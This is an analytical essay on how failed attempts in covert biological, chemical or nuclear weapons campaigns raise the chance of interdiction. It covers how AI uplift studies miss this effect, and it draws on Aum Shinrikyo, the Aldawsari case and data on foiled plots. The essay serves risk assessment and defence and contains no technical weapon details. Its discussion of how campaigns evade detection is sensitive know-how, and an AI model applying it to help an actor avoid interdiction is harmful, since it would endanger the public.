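# How the risk of being caught builds up over repeated attempts to develop a weapon

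## Why the number of failures matters to the risk of misuse

A covert weapons effort is secret work by a state, group or individual to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Such work often fails many times before it succeeds. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that anyone trying to build a biological weapon may need several rounds of designing, building and testing. Each failed round uses up money, materials and time, and gives the authorities another chance to notice the effort.

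AI matters here because it can help people work out why an attempt failed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could help non-state actors acquire biological agents faster. Having fewer failures makes the work both easier and harder to detect, and the usual way of estimating misuse risk does not separate these two effects.

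A campaign is the whole series of attempts by one actor to develop a weapon. It can end in success, when an attempt works; in interdiction, when authorities act to stop it; or in abandonment, when the actor gives up. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo abandoned its biological campaign. Righetti recounts that the group failed several times to make biological agents, gave up, and made a chemical weapon instead, so it clearly still wanted to kill people.

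### The basic terms

A harmless example illustrates the terms. A girl wants to bake a birthday cake in secret while her father works in the next room. Each cake she puts in the oven is an attempt, meaning one complete try that ends in success or failure. (In a weapons campaign, an attempt may be a try at a single technical step or at the whole weapon.) Detection occurs when someone with the power to act becomes aware of activity he could look into, as when her father smells a burnt cake. Interdiction happens only if he goes into the kitchen and stops the baking. Detection need not lead to interdiction, since he may assume the smell comes from the toaster and do nothing.

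Exposure is the probability that interdiction has ended the campaign by a given point. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of interdiction before the next attempt. Exposure is 10% after one failure and 19% after two, because the second failure can lead to interdiction only if the first did not. After three failures it is about 27%. Exposure rises even though each failure carries the same risk, because the developers run that risk again each time.

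If the girl has an AI cooking assistant, her uplift is how much more likely she is to bake successfully than she would be without it.

A few further quantities determine how a campaign goes:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that a single attempt succeeds technically | Chance that one cake comes out well |
| *d* | Probability that a failed attempt leads to interdiction before the next one | Chance that a burnt cake brings the father in |
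| Background hazard, *h* | Yearly rate of interdiction that applies however many attempts the actor makes | Chance that he comes in for a glass of water |
| Attempt rate, *r* | Attempts completed per year | Cakes per afternoon |
| Attempt budget | Largest number of attempts the actor can or will make, given money, materials, time and the risk of interdiction | Cakes she can bake before the eggs, or her nerve, run out |

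### What an uplift study measures

Researchers run human uplift studies to test whether AI helps people with difficult technical work. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines these as studies that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. Usually the researchers randomly assign participants to receive either the AI system or something else, because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who do not. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. All but one were randomised trials with at least two groups, and six dealt mainly with biology. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

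METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a typical biology study in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet.

Measured uplift depends on what the control group could use. Some studies allow the control group only ordinary internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. A trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the developer's new model with another AI model, Kimi K3, so its result measures how much more one model helps than the other, not how much AI helps compared with having none.

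Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next. A study may also find no gain, or a loss, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer. A risk analyst needs the definition given above, which compares the same actor with and without AI, but no trial can measure that difference directly. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. They must also pick one route to the goal, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on the others.

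Trials are also limited in a way that matters more for failures, because nobody is looking for the participants. When an attempt fails, they lose some time and materials and may start again, and no investigator learns of it. Righetti points out that such trials can leave out real-world obstacles, and so defines laboratory success as what an actor could achieve if law enforcement did not intervene, and treats the risk of being stopped as a separate factor.

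### From stage results to an estimate of risk

Analysts who want an overall figure combine trial results, test scores and expert judgement in a product of three terms. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it in this form:

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *H*

The expected harm from attacks in a year is the product of *N*, the number of attacks that people attempt; *P*, the probability that an attack succeeds; and *H*, the expected harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product in a world with AI and in a world without it. AI can raise any of the three terms.

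*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits *N* into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could affect the two differently. It could give more people an incentive to attack, and it could let each of them work faster. A companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks an actor can launch, from "efficacy uplift", an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds.

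The success term is itself usually a product. An actor has to get through a series of stages, and a failure at any of them sinks the whole effort, so

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the probability of passing that stage for an actor who has passed all the earlier ones. As Anterola and colleagues observe, this is exact and does not require the stages to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier successes as given. Take four stages with an illustrative 50% chance each. The product is 6.25%. If AI lifts one stage to 80%, the product rises to 10%. If a different stage is close to impossible, the product stays close to zero however much AI helps elsewhere.

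An actor can pass some stages by any one of several routes. For these stages, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each route fails and subtract the product from one. The same calculation applies to an actor who repeats one route. If each try has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three tries at 20% each give about a 49% chance. An analyst can then enter 49% as the probability of passing the stage, but readers of the formula can't see that this figure assumes three tries.

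### What a single success probability leaves out

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues deliberately gave up some detail to keep their questions to experts simple. They asked for one joint probability covering every use of a given tactic within an attack, even where the attacker might use it several times. They acknowledge that later uses may be more likely to succeed than the first. This seems a reasonable simplification for a criminal group that attacks many companies a year. For a covert weapons campaign it loses more information, because much of the actor's risk of being caught comes from failed attempts.

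In a hypothetical trial, 100 people each get one try with a 50% chance of success, and another 100 each get up to five tries with a 13% chance on every try. About half of each group succeeds, so the groups would get about the same score if the trial recorded only who eventually succeeded. But the first group fails about 50 times in total, compared with about 336 times for the second.

Now move both groups out of the laboratory, so that a failure may bring in the authorities before the next try. For the people with a single try nothing changes, because they have no next try to lose. The table shows what happens to 100 campaigns with up to five tries each, for three made-up values of *d*:

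| Chance that a failure leads to interdiction (*d*) | Success | Interdiction | Abandonment after five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| 30% | 30 | 58 | 12 |

The technical skill is the same in every row. An analyst who applied the trial's 50% figure outside the trial would overstate the actors' chances in the last two rows, and could not correct the figure without knowing how many attempts it took to reach it.

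Splitting *N* into actors and attempts accounts for repeated tries, but it does not fully solve the problem. Anterola and colleagues define *N* as a number of independent attempts, and tries within one campaign are not independent. If an actor planning five tries is interdicted after the second, the last three never happen. The same is true if the second try succeeds and the actor wanted only one success. Multiplying 100 actors by five tries by a 13% chance of success per try gives 65 successes, while the table shows between 30 and 50.

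Failures also differ in how much they reveal. Some may go unnoticed while others prompt an inspection, and *d* is an average over both. The actor also learns from failures, so *p* may rise from one attempt to the next. A study that reports only a final score does not show either effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) tabulates past uplift studies, and several of the results are a single ratio, such as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that future evaluations should measure troubleshooting and recovery from failure separately from planning and physical execution. Results in that form would be much more useful here, particularly if the researchers also counted the failures.

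### Two ways in which preventing failures adds risk

If AI raises *p* and changes nothing else, more attempts work, which is the effect that uplift studies try to measure. With fewer failures, authorities also have fewer chances to step in, so the campaign is more likely to stay undiscovered. How much of the added risk comes from each effect?

A campaign that succeeds only with AI's help would otherwise have ended because the actor ran out of attempts and gave up, or because the authorities stopped it. In the first case, AI adds risk by making an attempt work within the number the actor had anyway. In the second, it adds risk by preventing the failures that would have led the authorities to the actor. The difference matters to a defender because better investigation of failures can stop only the campaigns in which failures would have given the actor away.

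How much of the uplift is technical and how much comes from lower exposure depends on what limits the number of attempts. An actor who can make only one attempt gains nothing from lower exposure between attempts, so all of the uplift is technical. An actor with unlimited money and patience, and some chance of success on each attempt, would eventually succeed without AI unless authorities ended the campaign first. AI can therefore raise this actor's chance of success only by reducing the number of failures, which gives authorities less time to intervene.

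Real actors fall somewhere between and face different limits. Some may run out of money or materials after a few attempts. Others may stop early for fear of arrest, so their attempt budget depends on the risk, and they may continue longer if they expect fewer failures. If interdiction comes mostly from the background hazard, which grows with time whether or not attempts fail, preventing failures reduces the risk of interdiction only by shortening the campaign.

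## How failed attempts come to the notice of authorities, and when they act

So far a single number, *d*, has represented everything between a failed attempt and the end of a campaign. In practice, a failure ends the campaign only if several people act. For example, a neighbour has to notice a smell and ring the police, an officer has to pass the call on, and someone has to decide that it deserves a visit. If any of them does nothing, the actor loses time and materials, but the campaign goes on.

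### The chain from a trace to interdiction

A failure leads to interdiction through roughly seven links:

1. The failure leaves a trace, such as an injury, a complaint or a repeat order.
2. Someone notices the trace and finds it odd.
3. That person reports it to the authorities.
4. An official links the report to other information about the same person or place.
5. An agency opens an investigation.
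6. Investigators find enough evidence to meet the legal test for a search or an arrest.
7. The authorities act before the next attempt.

Detection comes at the third link, or at the second if the person who notices is a police officer. The later links determine whether detection turns into interdiction. The chance of getting through all of them is a product:

*d* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₇

Here each *q* is the probability that a link holds, given that all the earlier ones have held. For illustration, *d* is 48% if every *q* is 90%, and 8% if every *q* is 70%. So the people at each link may do their jobs fairly well and together still miss most failed attempts.

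Real cases often skip links in this chain. A relative who names both the plotter and the plan gives the police enough to open an investigation without anyone having to connect the two. Timing also complicates the calculation. If investigators need six months to act and the actor tries again every month, the first failure adds nothing to *d* as defined here, even if it eventually leads to an arrest. An analyst has to attribute that arrest to a later failure or include it in the background hazard.

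One failure can leave several traces, such as complaints from different neighbours. Suppose each trace has a 30% chance of reaching the police, and the police have a 30% chance of acting on what reaches them. With one trace, the chance that a failure leads to interdiction, *d*, is 9%. With three traces, the chance that at least one reaches the police is about 66%, and *d* rises to about 20%. More traces cannot raise *d* above 30%, because they all go to the same police force, which has a 30% chance of acting however many it receives.

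This matters even more over a series of failures. If the force's willingness to act is fixed and doesn't vary from one failure to the next, the risk of exposure over the whole campaign also stays below 30%, reaching about 29% after three such failures. An analyst who treated each failure as an independent 20% risk would put it at nearly 50%.

### What makes exposure grow

Someone developing a weapon risks discovery with each failed attempt and every hour spent on the work. A family member who knows about it may also tell the authorities.

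Exposure from the attempts themselves grows with the number of tries, because each try may require new supplies and each failure may cause an accident, an injury or a complaint from a neighbor. Most of this exposure is included in *d*.

Time-driven exposure, measured by the background hazard *h*, grows with the length of the campaign. Officers watching a known suspect may notice signs of the work, or police may discover it by chance while investigating something else.

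The risk that someone will expose the group grows with the number of people who know about its work, including informants, disillusioned members and worried relatives. Most of this risk is counted in *h*, since every month gives a doubting member another chance to talk. Some is counted in *d*, because a failure may drive a member out or force the group to look for help.

AI that prevents failures does little to stop a worried relative from reporting a campaign. How much it can lower the risk of being caught therefore depends on whether failures or such reports more often expose campaigns.

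### Aum Shinrikyo: many signals and late action

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as Shoko Asahara's yoga school in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. On 20 March 1995, its members released a nerve agent on five Tokyo subway trains. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured.

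Much of what outsiders know about the group's weapons work comes from *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a Center for a New American Security study that draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Two other accounts help show what the authorities knew. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a chronology that congressional staff set out seven months after the attack. *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway* (2026) is by the Tokyo writer Schreiber. The table gives the main signals.

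| Date | Signal | Who held it | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families complain that the group kidnaps and assaults recruits | Police | Police do not follow the complaints up | Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations; Schreiber |
| November 1989 | A lawyer acting for the families disappears with his wife and son; relatives find a badge of the group in their home | Police | Police visit the group 16 days after the murders, when Asahara is in Germany | Danzig and colleagues |
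| 1993 | About 100 people complain of fumes from one of the group's buildings in Tokyo | Police, who take samples | Nobody tests the samples until after the subway attack | Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations; Bleek |
| July 1994 | A strong odour spreads near the group's rural compound | Police, whom residents call | The group refuses them entry and they leave it there | Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations |
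| Summer 1994 | Purchases of materials lead back to a front company | Nagano prefectural police | The investigation continues | Schreiber |
| November 1994 | Soil from around the compound contains nerve-agent residue | National police laboratory | Several police forces agree to search the group's sites together | Schreiber |
| January to March 1995 | The press reports the residue, and later a coming raid | Everyone, including the group | Asahara orders the subway attack to prevent the raid | Schreiber; Japan's Ministry of Justice |

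People almost always noticed things and told the police, so detection, in the sense used here, came years before the attack. The failures came later, at different stages. In 1993 a report did not lead to an investigation because the police did not test the samples they had. In July 1994 the response got no further than the compound gate.

The clearest case of a failed attempt leaving a trace is from 1993, when the group tried to spread a biological agent from the roof of its own building. As far as anyone knows, the attempt harmed no people, but the neighbours could smell it, and it drew about a hundred complaints and a police visit. Bleek reports that earlier in the same campaign, in 1990, members sprayed large volumes of liquid around several prominent sites, but nobody fell ill and no authority noticed.

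It's easy to judge the police too harshly. Danzig and colleagues found the group's intentions and abilities difficult to establish even afterwards, with members answering questions, and they think it would have been far harder at the time. They also note that the group gained legal recognition as a religious body in August 1989, which gave it some protection against state intervention. This may help explain the police's caution, but a second visit still seems warranted after the group refused entry to officers investigating a strange smell. The smell came less than two weeks after members had released a nerve agent in Matsumoto, killing seven people, but suspicion for that attack had first fallen on a local resident.

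By November 1994 the police knew about the purchases and had the soil evidence, so lack of knowledge was no longer the main problem, yet four months passed before the attack. Takashi Kakimi, then head of the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau, later said that the searches were planned for as early as 22 March 1995, two days after the attack. In the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, he regrets the indecision and says that the police could have searched before completing their investigations. The police face a dilemma at this sixth link, because they may find too little for a conviction if they search too early, but waiting for a complete case may mean acting too late.

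#### What police pressure did short of interdiction

Police can slow a weapons campaign without ending it, an effect missing from a model whose only outcomes are interdiction or nothing. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of the group's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. According to Bleek, the group took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. Danzig and colleagues conclude that policing of the group was plainly lax, but that sporadic investigations, or just the expectation of them, still held the weapons work back a great deal. In the model's terms, the arrests lowered the attempt rate, *r*.

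Police pressure can make an actor give up. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011) describes a plot against the Brooklyn Bridge that the plotter and his superiors called off after New York police learned of it and stepped up surveillance around the bridge. In 1995, by contrast, Aum expected a raid and attacked first.

The effect of pressure from authorities depends partly on what the actor has ready. When Aum came under pressure in 1990, it had no working weapon and lost time. By 1995 it had a weapon, though a poor one, and the prospect of interdiction gave the group a reason to use it. Models of exposure usually assume that the risk of interdiction does not change how fast an actor moves, but this may be wrong for an actor close to success.

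Danzig and colleagues find that repeated accidents in both programmes did not deter the group. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened it. If so, a failure that the authorities ignore may change the actor's later exposure, since the actor may conclude that the next attempt is safe and keep going for longer.

The risk of people exposing the weapons work was also low, partly because a small circle of leaders did most of it. Danzig and colleagues point out that this protected the secret but cut the group off from skills it needed, and they expect other groups to face the same dilemma. An AI system that supplied the missing skills would let a group keep its circle small without the failures that usually result. An analyst who looked only at failed attempts would miss this benefit to secrecy.

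### Khalid Aldawsari: a report that led to an arrest

Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, planned to build a bomb. The bomb would have been a conventional explosive, but U.S. prosecutors charged him with attempted use of a weapon of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) describes the case as prosecutors presented it at trial.

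On 1 February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious purchase that Aldawsari had attempted. The freight company where he had tried to have the order delivered also called the police. The FBI opened an investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's arrest announcement, *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* (2011), agents obtained legal authority to monitor his communications and searched his flat twice that month. They found materials, equipment and a journal. The Associated Press (2011) dates the arrest to 23 February, 22 days after the supplier's report. A judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

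Every step succeeded, and quickly. Unlike the complaints about Aum, the supplier's report named a person, described one specific act, and went straight to an agency with the power to investigate. Residents who complain about a smell can't say what it is or who made it, so someone else has to find out before the police have a case.

The case does not prove that *d* is high. Aldawsari's journal indicated that he had been planning an attack for years, and other purchases had gone through two months earlier. The US attorney for the district said at the sentencing that Aldawsari might well have gone undetected if private citizens had not spoken up. Prosecutors have reasons to praise cooperative members of the public in a press release, but here the US attorney was also conceding how much depended on them.

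An order for materials gave him away before he had built anything, rather than a failed attempt at making the weapon. An actor who succeeds on the first attempt also has to obtain materials, so AI that prevented technical failures would not have removed this signal. It would remove only the further orders that an actor places after a failure. Analysts should therefore separate the risk of detection that comes with every attempt from the risk that comes only with failed ones, because better troubleshooting reduces only the second.

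### How foiled plots first came to light

Two cases can show where a chain holds or breaks, but not how often. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used public sources to collect 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Plotters carried out an attack in 18 of them, successfully or not, and authorities foiled the other 68. The study recorded the clue that first brought each foiled plot to official attention. The last column below is a rough sorting by what drives exposure and does not come from the study.

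| First clue | Foiled plots | What mainly drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 | People |
| Plotter approaches an undercover agent or informant | 12 | People |
| Plotter looks for partners online | 3 | People |
| Plotter threatens the target directly | 2 | The plotter's own choice |
| Earlier terrorist activity, or links to known suspects | 17 | Time and people |
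| Investigation of another crime | 12 | Time, and sometimes preparation |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 | Mixed |

At least 27 of the 68 plots, or 40%, came to light because someone who knew about the plan talked, or because a plotter confided in the wrong person. Police found others by chance. In six cases they were dealing with a routine matter, such as a traffic stop or a parole violation, and in another six they were investigating crimes that plotters often commit in preparation, such as robbery. In one case that Carafano and colleagues describe, Los Angeles police arrested two men for robbery, and a search of a flat turned up a list of targets.

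The first clue came from federal law enforcement in 20 plots, the public in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in 13. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, similarly argues that authorities usually disrupt plots because they get precise information about particular people, mostly from local and domestic work, and seldom because an analyst pieces together faint hints. Both studies concern plots against the United States and probably share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different countries.

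#### From the first clue to a full investigation

Strom and colleagues also recorded what led the authorities to open a full investigation. In 31 of the foiled plots, the first clue was enough. In 34, officers had to follow it up, for example by a search or surveillance. Only three depended on a link to another investigation or to existing intelligence, though the researchers warn that public records understate this last group. Still, for most of these plots, such links mattered less than looking into the clue itself.

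The plots that reached an attack show what happens when nobody does. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in seven of the 18, and in four of these the authorities had not fully pursued them. The failures fell at different links:

- Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had entered the country and did not tell the FBI in good time.
- Before the attempted bombing of an airliner at Christmas 2009, the attacker's father told American officials that he was worried about his son. They opened a file, but did not add the son to the screening database because they lacked specific information.
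- Before the shootings at Fort Hood in 2009, the FBI read the gunman's messages to an extremist cleric and decided that his research explained them.
- Before the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, police drafted an affidavit for a warrant to search one attacker's home and never carried out the search.

The father was the sort of witness investigators hope for, and he came forward unprompted. His case shows that even a report from such a witness does not automatically expose an attempt.

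Investigators sometimes delay arrests so they can gather evidence while watching the suspects. Carafano and colleagues describe one such case, the plot against the army base at Fort Dix. A shop clerk alerted the authorities to a video of men firing weapons, and the FBI then spent 16 months on the case and infiltrated the group before making arrests.

#### What these figures can say about weapons campaigns

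The figures are only a loose guide to covert weapons work. Just seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the rest were bombings or shootings, which seldom need repeated technical attempts. None of the coding scheme's 14 types of first clue is an accident, an injury or a failed test. The data therefore can't provide a value for *d* or show that technical failures rarely matter in the longer, harder campaigns that concern analysts of biological risk.

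In the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the acquisition or storage of materials was never the first clue, though searches that followed other clues often turned materials up. They call the reason for this an open question. Aldawsari's arrest, a little over a year after their study period ends, shows that an attempted purchase can be the first clue.

The chance that a plot fails does not seem to rise steadily with the number of people involved. Nearly 30% of plots by single actors reached an attack, against an average of 16% for groups, which fits the idea that more people mean more exposure. But large groups carried out 20% of their plots and small groups only 11%, the reverse of what we would expect if exposure simply rose with the number of people who knew. The numbers are small, and large organisations may have had better training or discipline. Either way, the figures do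 not support estimating a group's risk by multiplying a fixed risk per person by its size.

### The cases missing from the record

All these counts leave out plots that never became public. Some actors give up before anyone notices, others may still be at work, and authorities stop some plots in secret. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and several widely available terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks altogether.

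Strom and colleagues estimate that the United States stops about 80% of plots of this kind, assuming their cases are broadly representative. They acknowledge that plots foiled in secret and plots that ended on their own are probably underreported. Counting more of the secretly foiled plots would raise the share, while counting more of those that ended on their own would lower it. The researchers also excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, partly because police give such attacks lower priority. Authorities had foiled none of these attacks in advance, and including them would have lowered the share to about 30%.

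The gap is worse for *d*, because the analyst needs a count of failures as well as plots. Suppose public records describe ten failed attempts, four of which led to interdiction, giving an estimate of 40%. If another 30 failures went unnoticed, the true figure is 10%. We know about Aum's failures in 1990 largely because the group went on to kill people, and members imprisoned as a result were willing to talk. If the group had lost interest after 1990, those failures would probably not appear in any study.

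Estimating *d* link by link still requires guesswork, but makes the guesswork easier to see. Police and regulators can often say how many incoming reports they follow up and how long a search warrant takes. Nobody can count unnoticed traces, so estimates for the first two links need a wide range, and so does the estimate of *d*.

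## The chance of success when every failure carries the same risk

Even a rough range for *d* is useful, because a short formula uses *p* and *d* to calculate the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. The simplest version assumes that *p* and *d* stay the same across attempts and that the background hazard is zero. The actor keeps trying until one attempt succeeds or the authorities intervene.

### From one attempt to a whole campaign

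Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *d* is 5%. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 work and 900 fail. Of the 900 failures, 45 lead to interdiction and 855 leave the actor free to try again. The chance that a campaign continues after any given attempt is therefore

*s* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

which here is 85.5%. To succeed on exactly the third attempt, an actor has to fail twice without interdiction and then succeed, which has probability *s*²*p*. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on up to the *n*th gives *p* + *ps* + *ps*² + … + *ps*ⁿ⁻¹. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

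chance of success within *n* attempts = *p*(1 − *s*ⁿ) / (1 − *s*)

If the actor can go on indefinitely, *s*ⁿ shrinks to zero and the formula becomes

*P* = *p* / (1 − *s*) = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

A quicker way to calculate *P* is to count only the attempts that end a campaign. Of every 1,000 attempts, 855 let the campaign continue and only delay its outcome. Of the other 145, 100 are successes, so *P* is 100/145, or 69%.

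| Attempts the actor can make | Success if failures carry no risk | Success if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% |

With interdiction, the chance of success levels off at 69%, and all the attempts after the twentieth add only three percentage points. Leaving out *d* therefore makes little difference for an actor limited to five attempts, but a large difference for one who can keep trying indefinitely.

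Most successful campaigns also fail several times first. Only about one in seven succeeds on the first attempt, and the average is 5.9 failures before the success. Each of those failures could have exposed the campaign, but the authorities didn't detect it.

### The odds form

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In each round, success has probability *p* and interdiction has probability (1 − *p*)*d*. The odds that the campaign ends in success are the ratio of the two:

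*P* / (1 − *P*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d*

In the example, the odds that an attempt works are 1 to 9. Dividing them by 0.05 gives odds of 20 to 9 that the campaign succeeds, which is again a 69% chance.

It follows that doubling the odds that an attempt works has exactly the same effect on campaign success as halving *d*. Either change takes the campaign odds to 40 to 9, or 82%. (Doubling the odds means raising *p* from 10% to about 18%, not to 20%.)

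Halving *d* has the same effect on the chance of eventual success as doubling the odds of success per attempt only if the actor has no limit on attempts. With five attempts, halving *d* raises the chance of success from 37% to 39%, while doubling the odds per attempt raises it to 58%.

### Interdiction and the number of failures

The expected number of failures in an unlimited campaign is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*), or 6.2 in the example. Each one carries a 5% chance of interdiction, so

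probability of interdiction = *d* × expected number of failures

which is 31%. This may look like the mistake of adding up risks that should compound, but the expected number counts only failures that actually happen, and no more happen once a campaign is over. If the actor could never succeed, exposure would climb towards 100%. Here it stops at 31% because the other 69% of campaigns succeed first.

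The relation still holds if *p* changes during the campaign, provided *d* stays the same. If the number of attempts is limited, the analyst has to leave out a failure on the last permitted attempt, because no attempt follows it.

If *p* rises from 10% to 20%, expected failures fall from 6.2 to 3.3. Interdiction falls in the same proportion, from 31% to 17%, and success rises to 83%. So doubling the chance that an attempt works multiplies campaign success by only about 1.2. The factor depends heavily on *d*, as these illustrative values show:

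| *d* | Success, *p* = 10% | Success, *p* = 20% | Ratio | Expected failures, *p* = 10% | Expected failures, *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 1.05 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 69% | 83% | 1.21 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 1.83 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When *d* is 1%, the actor would very probably have succeeded anyway, so a higher *p* mostly saves time and materials. When *d* is 50%, few campaigns last beyond two or three attempts, so success depends almost entirely on the quality of each attempt. When *d* is 100%, the actor gets only one attempt, and the ratio is exactly 2.

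For expected harm, though, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio. Doubling *p* from 10% to 20% adds 4 points to the overall chance of success when *d* is 1% and about 15 when *d* is 50%. The gain is largest when *d* is about 17%, where the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%. Even if a trial found that AI doubles the success rate per attempt, estimating the added risk would therefore also require an estimate of *d*.

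### Campaigns with several steps

A weapon usually takes several technical steps, and an actor who has mastered one can often keep the result and move on to the next. If each step has its own run of attempts, the chance of completing the campaign is the product of the chances of completing each step. With four steps, each with a *p* of 10% and a *d* of 5%, that chance is 23%. Doubling *p* at every step multiplies the chance of completing each step by 1.2, which more than doubles the overall chance, to 48%.

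*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses nearly the same model for cyberattacks. Attackers try to break through a series of defences, never have to break the same one twice, and risk detection as they go. Lohn calculates the average number of failures at each defence, (1 − *p*)/*p*, and raises the chance of escaping detection after a single failure, 1 − *d*, to that power. With a *p* of 10% and a *d* of 5%, the average is nine failures and the result is 0.95⁹, or 63%, compared with 69% from the formula above.

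The gap arises because the number of failures varies widely. Having fewer failures than average raises an attacker's chance of escape by more than an equal number of extra failures lowers it, so the average chance across all attackers is higher than the chance for an attacker with the average number of failures.

Even an error of six points per step compounds over many steps. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take 20 attempts on average to break, with a 5% detection rate. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. On the same assumptions, letting the number of failures vary raises it to about 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion, that a few more layers can offset a huge number of attackers, still holds after the correction, since doubling the defences to 30 lowers the chance to about 0.02%.

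### Whether attempts are independent

The assumption that *p* never changes is doubtful because people learn. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), using three sets of records: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the careers of 253,579 people behind start-up companies, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person.

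If attempts were independent, the last failure before a success should be no better on average than the first. In all three datasets it was better, though the evidence for start-ups was weaker. By the last failure, grant applications scored higher, start-ups raised more money, and attacks wounded more people.

Learning from failures raises a campaign's chance of success. If *p* starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points after each failure, with *d* still at 5%, the campaign has a 79% chance of success, compared with 69% if *p* stays at 10%. The expected number of failures drops from 6.2 to 4.1. An analyst who measured *p* on the first attempt and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate the campaign's chance of success.

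But learning should also make long runs of failure rarer, and Yin and colleagues found them to be more common than chance alone would predict. They explain this by how much people reuse from earlier attempts. Some keep what worked and improve steadily, while others keep reworking parts that were already good and don't improve. Those who eventually succeeded and those who didn't performed about equally well on their first attempt. By the second failure, the time between attempts had begun to shrink, but only for those who eventually succeeded. If covert weapons programmes behave the same way, *p* rises for some actors and stays flat for others, so no single learning rate describes them all.

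The study's findings may well not apply to weapons development. An attack that kills nobody is a different sort of failure from a technical step that doesn't work, and a terrorist organisation that has carried out many attacks has mostly given up on secrecy. The study is good evidence against assuming that attempts are independent, but it can't be used to estimate a learning rate for weapons development.

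*d* may not be constant either, since evidence from one failure can make the next more dangerous for the actor.

### When actors differ

The formula also treats all actors as identical. Criminologists study a quantity similar to *d*, the risk of arrest per crime. In *Linking the Crime and Arrest Processes*, Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues (2010) set out to measure how this risk varies between individuals. In covert weapons work, *d* probably varies between actors too. Some may have watchful neighbours while others live far from anyone, and some police forces may follow up reports that others would ignore.

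Suppose half the actors have a *d* of 1% and half a *d* of 20%, all with a *p* of 10%. Their chances of success are 92% and 36%, which average 64%. An analyst who used the mean *d* of 10.5% for everyone would estimate 51%. This is too low because the actors with a *d* of 1% are 40 percentage points above that estimate, while those with a *d* of 20% are only 16 below it.

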